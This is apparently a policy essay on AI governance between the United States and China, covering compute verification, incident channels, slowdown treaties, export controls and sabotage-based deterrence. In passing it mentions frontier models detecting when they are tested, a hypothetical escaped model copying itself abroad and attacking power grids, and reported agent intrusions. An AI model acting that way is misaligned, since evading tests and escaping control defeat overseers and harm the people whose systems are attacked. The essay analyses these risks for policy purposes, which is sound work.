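| Features inside the chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Some security features are common, but verification needs more research | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
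| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Needs development | A builder might fake work that passes the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially and have reasons to do so | Ready to use | Few people may know, and those may be loyal |
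| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their usual means | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The physical sensors let inspectors check a data centre's declared work against its power use, somewhat as an auditor checks accounts. If the power use corresponds to 100 units of computation, and repeating samples of the declared work confirms only 80, the owner has to explain the other 20. To do this reliably, inspectors need good estimates of how much power each kind of work should take, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. They treat satellite images and other public information only as supplements to the six layers.

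Only the methods that rely on people are ready, and Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear. They expect a determined builder could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. In July 2026 Alexander estimated that the monitoring equipment for *AI 2040* would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, which is far less than the technology companies spend on data centres every year. The delay matters more than the price, because in the meantime the parties to an agreement could check little more than whether chips were where their owners said.

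In *AI 2040*, the two governments pause all new training during the first year because it is easier to check that nobody is training anything than that a training run follows complicated rules. Existing models keep running, and both sides fit the data centres with devices that detect new training.

Even perfect verification would not show whether a model is aligned. Inspectors might prove that a model came from a particular training run and scored below some limit on a test of dangerous behaviour, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to show that the test measured the right thing. This is a serious gap because frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them. Verification would help indirectly, because outside researchers could study a model with accurate, complete training records, and rivals that trusted the checks would have less reason to hurry.

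Séb Krier, a former British government official, objects that using network taps for monitoring would give states new means of control, and that *AI 2040* is better designed to catch builders who cheat than to stop governments from abusing what they learn. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the American government can already see what happens in data centres whenever it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see it too.

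That overstates what American officials can do now, since no American regulator has a clear right to inspect an internal model. Krier's worry about abuse is reasonable, and Baker and colleagues share part of it. They suggest equipment that reveals only whether a builder is complying, checks limited to projects that use thousands of chips, and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement. The size limit would protect most people's privacy, but checks would miss dangerous systems if those needed fewer chips.

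### Why detection will probably get harder

AI developers keep finding ways to do the same training with less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, close to the rate researchers have measured for language models in the past. A system that takes 4 × 10²⁸ operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in five years. The project with 300,000 chips could then train it in 16 days instead of almost 11 years, without buying more chips.

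Better chips would add to this, because a project could do the same work with less electricity in a smaller building. But a commenter on *AI 2040* notes that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project that couldn't buy replacements would shrink.

Spreading training over several sites also weakens some of the traces. Google trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre in 2023, so this is an ordinary engineering choice. Each site can be smaller and use less power, which makes satellite images less useful. The project still needs at least as many chips in total, so chip sales records lose much less of their value.

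The main disagreement is about how quickly better methods would reach a hidden project. Methods can leak or be published, whereas chips have to be physically delivered. In *AI 2040*, governments therefore slow the invention of new methods while letting the number of monitored chips grow. One critic discussing the scenario thinks this won't be enough, because scientists may publish a method so efficient that modest hardware can produce superhuman AI. He wants to restrict what researchers can share with each other. Another commenter asks what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, since each could run it secretly and would know that the other could too.

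The AI Futures Project answers that sudden leaps of this kind have been rare, and it sees no reason to expect them to become more common under its plan. They have been rare historically, but human brains are evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as one H100. If developers came close to that efficiency, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million human-level minds.

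Other critics would limit the number of chips instead, because factories are easier to monitor than ideas. One of them estimates a chance of over 70% that spies would discover a covert project, assuming governments have already dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then be more conspicuous, but it would also be a larger share of the remaining chips.

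Alexander accepts that counting chips will work only for a limited time. Once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous system, he writes, anyone could be hiding a few such computers, and an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible to check. He expects this to happen within a few decades.

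## What governments have agreed and could agree

So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong. They have no agreement that lets their inspectors count each other's chips.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first of these talks in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired it. Discussing AI at trade negotiations is convenient because both sides already attend them, but a dispute over tariffs could easily delay the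 AI talks.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published a statement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical statements. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange of views by the end of November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference is that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Because both governments published these promises, they are the firmest commitments the two have made to each other on AI in 2026.

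The dialogue and incident channel that the US and China have agreed to are very modest. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

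In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also confirmed the plan for direct alerts about serious incidents. Of these measures, sharing tests would probably help most against misalignment. American researchers who found a better way to detect hidden goals in models would be safer if Chinese developers used it too, and sharing it would reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

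### What Shenzhen added

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders and met Xi the next day. They agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship, according to the Chinese account quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. This is the closest either leader came to discussing loss of control, but it was a request from Xi, not a joint promise.

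Two more commitments are known only from later statements by American officials. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. On the same day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, explaining, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply.

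| Commitment | Who has stated it | Form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments | Written, September 2026 | Its agenda and goals |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Written, September 2026 | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent | Oral, November 2026 | What counts as major, how much involvement is enough, and how anyone would check |
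| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Oral, November 2026 | Everything |

The military understanding has a written precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House account kept by The American Presidency Project. The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but later officials can't look up what it requires. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

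Even a good text would not address most of the risk from a first builder, because the understanding covers how armies use AI, and a misaligned model could do damage from a company's data centre before any army had adopted it. A commander who approves every recommendation a machine makes would also still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on such recommendations unless governments spell out which decisions must stay with people.

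*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China dialogue on AI. As far as the public record shows, neither government had announced a result by early December.

### If one side lost control of a system

Suppose an American company's model copies itself to servers in several countries and starts breaking into Chinese power companies. Chinese officials would see a skilled attack by American software and might take it for an act of war. Through a communication channel between the two governments, American officials could tell them that the attack was an accident, how the model gets in, and which servers to disconnect. The channel would cost very little and could prevent a mistaken retaliation.

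The Chinese officials would have to believe the message, though, and a government that had launched the attack deliberately would also call it an accident. Technical details about how to stop the attack would make the message more believable, because a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to share them.

But the American officials can only report incidents they know about. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the officials would have had nothing to report during that week. The incident channel doesn't require companies to report incidents to their own governments, and American law only partly requires it.

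A government may also decide not to call, because reporting an escape would reveal how capable the system was and, if the project was secret, that it existed. Officials in the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The channel also doesn't give either government any power over the system. The American company would still have to shut down its own copies, and both governments would have to ask other countries to disconnect the rest.

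Older agreements suggest some improvements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. An AI version could require a call within 24 hours of a developer finding that a model has got into someone else's computers without permission. In 1988 the same two countries agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance, and governments could do the same for very large training runs. China doesn't seem to object in principle to giving advance notice, since it warned the United States of a long-range missile test in September 2024 even though no treaty required it to.

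### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump told reporters the day after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the lead was at least a year and perhaps two. Most published estimates are about half a year. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." If he meant it, that would rule out the mutual inspections that every serious proposal depends on.

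His officials gave further reasons. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accepted talks with China but said they must not drift towards "global governance". Bessent argued that American companies' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers already use.

Trump seemed more open to rules in November. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulation, but he also told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants the United States and China to coordinate their own rules without a world regulator. He hasn't said that this regulation would slow anyone down.

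China's position is less clear. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In its own statements on the two summits, China didn't refuse a slowdown as bluntly, but it didn't offer one either. A foreign ministry spokesman said in May that the two countries should promote AI development and govern AI better. In September he said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that AI development should benefit people widely, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

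China also has reason to distrust an American offer to freeze AI at its current level, because China is behind. On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made talks on AI safety less likely, because Beijing could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to.

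China wants American chips, and the United States could still offer to sell it more of them for data centres that American inspectors may visit. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, so the United States isn't offering this now.

### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would then cooperate globally. This order makes sense because a company can take the first step alone, and the evaluators could later check whether everyone was keeping to an agreed pace. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a coordinated slowdown.

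The first step has gone furthest, with evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The second has hardly begun. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, and competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law, so they would probably want the government's permission. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would avoid this problem because the government would impose the wait between models. Anthropic's own six-week delay is about a fifth of the American lead over China, which is a real loss but leaves most of the lead intact.

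The US-China dialogue began shortly after the essay appeared, but Trump and Xi had already agreed to it in May, so Amodei deserves little credit for it.

Other executives have since given similar warnings. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, but Congress did neither in the following weeks.

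### A treaty to stop

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any other country could join.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
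| Below 10²² operations | Allowed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if the developer declares it in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The limit is about a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so nobody could legally train even another model of that size. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors monitor. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would need almost five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. An owner who kept 16 chips outside the declared sites could therefore do little harm, unless many owners secretly combined theirs.

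Better training methods would weaken this limit. If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, then three years from now a run of 4 × 10²² operations will achieve what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today. The draft therefore lets a technical body lower the thresholds. It also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training.

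The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because it applies to what people think and write. American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret even when a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Banning information works best when few people know it, and thousands of people already know how to train language models.

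The coalition would pressure countries that break the rules or refuse to join, starting with trade restrictions. The draft allows sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against a dangerous project.

The institute's staff believe their treaty was technically workable when they wrote it, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. Trump's statements support this, since he wants to keep the lead that the treaty would require him to give up. China might find the treaty more attractive than its weak position suggests. It would lose its chance of catching up, but because it has far less compute than the United States, it would gain a good deal if both countries stopped.

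### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes slowing AI development rather than halting it permanently. After the first year's pause in training, the two governments each regulate their own companies and monitor each other's data centres to check that the rules are working.

This division of labour suits the American position better than the institute's treaty. No world body would license American companies, so Kratsios would have less to object to. But the Chinese inspectors in American data centres would be a much bigger obstacle for a president who doesn't want to "open it up".

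The two plans also reflect different views of what makes AI safer. A long halt is attractive if researchers have little idea how to align a superintelligence and can make progress without building stronger models. If they mainly learn from each new generation of models, they need development to continue, but slowly enough to study one model before the next arrives. Gan's model of safety research, in which time matters more than computing power, gives some support to both plans because both would provide more time.

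The AI Futures Project recommends the Plan A scenario but puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20%. Developing the monitoring equipment would take longer than the American lead would last, and perhaps longer than an intelligence explosion. If the equipment weren't ready when a frightened president first wanted an agreement, the two sides would have to rely on cruder checks.

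Governments can develop the equipment, train inspectors and agree on definitions without agreeing to slow down. Doing this now would give them a choice later that they don't have today. This seems the best use of the present dialogue, since neither leader would have to give up his stated position.

### Whether a secretive builder would sign and cheat

A government that wants to win has a good reason to sign an agreement and then break it, because the agreement would slow its rivals. The Soviet Union signed and then violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included intrusive inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in four years. But inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile. Inspections seem to make cheating harder,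 but a country can wait to cheat until they end.

Supporters of Plan A can reply that an agreement can work even if some cheats go undetected, as long as hidden projects advance more slowly than declared ones. The first builder would then still be a project that inspectors can examine.

The strength of this reply depends on how much additional chips speed up progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the declared projects use 24% of the world's AI compute and a hidden one uses 1.5%, a sixteenth as much. If progress is proportional to compute, the declared projects can slow to a tenth of their full speed and still advance faster than the hidden one. But in Gan's model, quadrupling the chips makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast. If AI research in general behaves like that, 16 times the chips give only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the speed. The declared projects would then still advance faster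 than the hidden one at half their full speed, but more slowly than it at a third.

They would also start with a lead, but the cheat could reduce it. A covert Chinese project could use every new method that China's declared companies discovered, and perhaps their trained models too. It would then have to make only the last part of the progress itself.

The reply fails for a complete halt, because a cheater who makes any progress moves faster than everyone who has stopped. The institute's treaty therefore has to meet a stricter standard and keep every hidden project too small to build superintelligence, even given years. But a halt gives cheaters no new methods to copy. The objection is stronger against a long halt than against a slowdown, but how much stronger depends on how well the ban on research works.

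Even a government that secretly broke an agreement could develop AI much more slowly than it would have without one. China has about 14% of the chips in Epoch AI's world total, and it can now use all of them openly. A hidden project with 1.5% of the world total would have roughly a tenth as many.

But if the project that cheated did win, it would be hurried and closed to outsiders, like the first builder in the original argument. An agreement makes that less likely by taking chips away from secret projects, but more likely by slowing down the projects that comply. The first effect is probably larger while secret projects remain small and inspectors keep finding them. As training becomes cheaper, the second effect will grow relative to the first, so a slowdown that begins soon and has a planned end is easier to defend than one that lasts for decades.

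A private company would find it much harder to cheat than a state would. Its government can search its offices, subpoena its records and arrest its managers, and under either plan that government would have promised the rival state to do so.

### What everyone else can do

An escaped system would not stay within the US and China, but the other 190 or so countries have no part in the US-China channel. They have some influence over an American or Chinese builder, but most of it depends on the builder wanting to sell to them or buy from them.

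#### The United Nations

The UN can study AI and host discussions. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel could give small countries an independent account of the risks, which they now learn about mostly from AI companies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

The UN can't compel the United States or China, the two leading countries, to do anything, because only the Security Council can impose binding measures on a state and both have a veto there. The International Atomic Energy Agency isn't an encouraging model either, though Amodei and others have compared the task to nuclear arms control. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to full inspections when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian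 sites the agency may visit. An AI agency with similar rules would have the least authority over the two countries that most need inspecting.

A narrower treaty looks more achievable. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation might cross its borders. They acted so quickly because a disaster had just happened. The United States and China are both members. A similar convention for AI would have entitled Australia to hear about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare files as soon as the US government knew of it.

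#### The European market

The European Commission can fine a company that sells AI models in Europe or make it withdraw them. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine for most breaches would be $1.5 billion. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, losing the market would cost $10 billion a year. That should be enough to make an ordinary company cooperate.

The AI Act may not apply to a model that stays inside the company that built it. The EU could amend the Act to require any company selling a frontier model in Europe to let inspectors examine the stronger models it hasn't released. American companies would dislike this, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. The amendment would also be useless against an army, or against a company so sure of reaching superintelligence within months that it no longer cared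 about European customers.

#### AI security institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and several other countries have similar bodies. These bodies can find faults that a developer missed, and their judgement doesn't depend on the developer's success. But developers give them access voluntarily, and usually to nearly finished models. A British official who thought an unreleased American model was misaligned could tell the company and the US government, but could then do little except warn the public.

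The institutes can examine many Chinese models without asking for access, because the developers publish the weights. This doesn't give them access to any better model that a Chinese company or ministry has kept private.

#### Suppliers of chips and machines

A few countries control parts of the AI chip supply chain that neither superpower can quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japanese companies make other essential equipment, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory those chips use.

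These countries have already used this power against China. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would treat this as a serious provocation. In October 2025, China answered American export restrictions with its own controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. Both sides then suspended their measures.

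Using the same power against an American builder would be far harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a legal claim over where they go. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. These governments would have to act together in response to a danger that their main ally denied.

Countries that host American companies' data centres are also losing influence. Their governments could inspect the data centres or cut off their power, but most American AI chips are in the United States, and Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. The new American chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although it exempts companies with American headquarters.

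The main drawback of withholding equipment is that it works slowly. A factory that lost ASML's engineers and spare parts would probably produce fewer chips within months, but the chips already in data centres are mostly new and would keep running for years. Suppliers could limit the size of a builder's next data centre, but they couldn't stop a system it had already trained.

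## Stopping a project or a running system without its builder's consent

Withholding equipment works slowly, so a government that wants to stop a project sooner may try to sabotage it or cut off its computing power. If a misaligned system is already acting on its own, somebody has to shut down the computers it is using, whether or not the builder agrees.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls affect the chips a project hasn't yet received. Suppose a builder's stock of chips would double every year if it could buy freely, and an embargo stops every delivery. After six months the builder has 71% of the chips it would otherwise have had, after one year 50%, and after two years 25%. Even a perfect embargo would have little effect on a training run due to finish within a few months.

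Cutting off rented chips could work much faster, because a cloud company can close a customer's account in a day. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route, written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A supplier now needs a licence to ship chips if it knows that the data centre will provide more computing power than about 760 H100s, or will serve companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Because the rule depends on what the supplier knows, a customer that hides its owners may still be able to rent the chips. The rule may also be less effective against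 customers who rent chips that arrived before it took effect.

Officials have struggled to enforce even the older controls. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer, passed restricted chips on to China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The following dates come from MeriTalk, Lau and colleagues, and Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

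| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | American and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed, and Nvidia puts the company on its no-sell list |
| Until about February 2026 | A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly keeps receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips |
| 29 October 2026 | *The New York Times* reports that US intelligence officials consider a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset |
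| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List |

Exporters need a licence to send American technology to anyone on the Entity List. The Commerce Department took at least 22 months to list Megaspeed after it began to investigate, but only 25 days after the newspaper story. It can list a company without a criminal conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens national security, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than with procedure. *The New York Times* also reported that after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce Department's agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and Nvidia says it had permission for its shipments.

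Much about the affair is still unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether the executive was a spy, and the Chinese government dismissed the claim.

According to an investigation cited by Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China by October 2025. If an H100-equivalent cost $20,000 to $30,000, that would be 67,000 to 100,000 of them, or up to a third of the 300,000 in the hidden project considered earlier. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, which may deter others but doesn't recover the chips already smuggled.

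Licensed sales may matter more than smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, that is roughly ten times what Megaspeed allegedly moved and almost a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

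If officials loosen chip controls one year and tighten them the next, the controls can still slow a rival down. But they are much less useful for coercion, because the rival can't tell what it would have to do to get the chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes technical changes that would make controls work faster. A chip could check its location and disable its main functions if it were in a forbidden country. Many existing chips would need only new firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. The proposal chiefly targets terrorists and small hostile states. China would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could lock, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in one of the company's products. Nvidia denied that the features existed.

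American export controls also restrain a builder that is unlikely to be first. They don't take chips away from an American company or a US government project. If the Chinese government wanted to stop either quickly, it would have to consider sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in a joint paper that a government would not wait for its rival to finish building a superintelligence. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 about losing control of a superintelligence. In their view, everyone would be in danger if the rival lost control of the system, and the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Either prospect gives other governments a reason to disable the project, and a builder that expects this has a reason not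 to start.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim could destroy them in return. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

Making the system safe would not remove the threat of attack, since rivals also fear a superintelligence that obeys its owner.

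Hendrycks and colleagues set out a series of steps that a rival could take, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning about the project from its staff, messages and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model or secretly making its training go worse |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disabling data centres or their power supply by hacking |
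| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They give several reasons to think sabotage would be easy. Most AI companies are poorly protected against spies and hackers. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer may not realise that a failure was deliberate. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. An enemy could still sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the builder values.

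Hendrycks and colleagues think hacking would probably be enough, without physical strikes. In case they are wrong, they want companies to put large data centres far from cities. Companies haven't always done so. For example, xAI built one of its largest in Memphis.

Deterrence requires each side to know a good deal about the other. A government must be able to tell a data centre being used to seek dominance from one that answers customers' questions. The builder must know that its rival is willing and able to act. Both sides must also understand the steps of escalation, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry these out and report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. They also recommend formal understandings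 against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They intend the standoff to be temporary, giving governments time and a motive to accept verification.

Secret sabotage is the kind least likely to start a war, but it doesn't deter anyone unless the attacker finds a way to take responsibility, because a builder that blames a failed training run on faulty software will try again.

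### When a rival would act

A simple inequality makes the logic clearer. A rival acts if

q × L > C,

where q is the chance that sabotage works in time, L is the loss that it would then avoid, and C is the cost of acting, including retaliation. Deterrence works if the builder expects the left side to be larger.

Sabotage works only if the rival attacks the right place, attacks in time, and disables what it hits. So q is the product of these three probabilities. Every number in the following illustration is invented, and L is 100.

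| Project | Type of attack | q | q × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Covert sabotage | 1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 27 | 5 | Acts |
| Open | Air strike | 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 72 | 60 | Acts |
| Secret | Covert sabotage | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 6 | 5 | Barely acts |
| Secret | Air strike | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 16 | 60 | Does not act |

Covert sabotage of the open project is less likely to succeed than an air strike, but its net benefit to the rival is higher, at 22 compared with 12. Secrecy cuts both values of q by 78%, because the rival finds out about the project later and is less sure where it is, and a rival that suspects nothing won't act at all.

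The rival may also be unsure whether the project is dangerous. If it thinks the chance of danger is only 20%, the expected loss falls from 100 to 20. Covert sabotage of the open project is then only just worthwhile (5.4 compared with 5), and no other attack in the table is worthwhile. Sabotage is also worth less if it only delays the project, because L is then the value of the delay.

Secrecy doesn't always protect the builder, though. If a government believes its survival is at stake, it might put L at 500, which raises q × L for a strike on the secret project to 80. The government would then attack despite an 84% chance of failure, including a 50% chance of hitting the wrong site.

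The inequality implies that a builder can avoid an attack through either openness or secrecy. A company that only wants to sell products can admit inspectors, which lowers its rival's estimate of L, while a state that wants dominance can hide its project, which lowers q. MAIM may therefore make threatening projects more secretive, even if it makes harmless ones more open.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

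Critics of MAIM include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists their main concerns as unclear red lines, the difficulty of observing progress, the risk of escalation, and the differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because a government knows when missiles are coming towards it. It is much less clear when an AI project becomes "destabilizing". Hendrycks and colleagues especially fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, rather than assisting people with it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, AI was speeding up research considerably but still mostly assisting people. A Chinese official who read the assessment would not know whether the company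 was years or months from a recursion.

If the official waited for proof, the attack might come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a recursion that makes progress ten times as fast. At that speed, while ministers debated for five weeks, the project would make progress that would normally take about a year.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) concludes that rivals would find it harder to follow one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A recent case supports this: METR could assess Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company gave it access. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already argued that spying on AI companies is easy and that the threat of sabotage would persuade builders to accept inspections. The claim about spying is plausible for a company whose staff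 talk freely over ordinary software, but much less so for a classified project with no outside connections.

Builders can also spread a project over many sites. Suppose an attacker must disable every site and has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. Its chance of success is 59% with five sites (0.9⁵) and 35% with ten. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, and the builder may be able to rent or seize replacement chips, since frontier developers use a minority of the world's supply. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that an attacker needn't hit every site if it can corrupt the software they share or threaten other targets. But corrupting the software might work only once, until the builder found the weakness, and threatening other targets would take the attacker straight to the most dangerous step.

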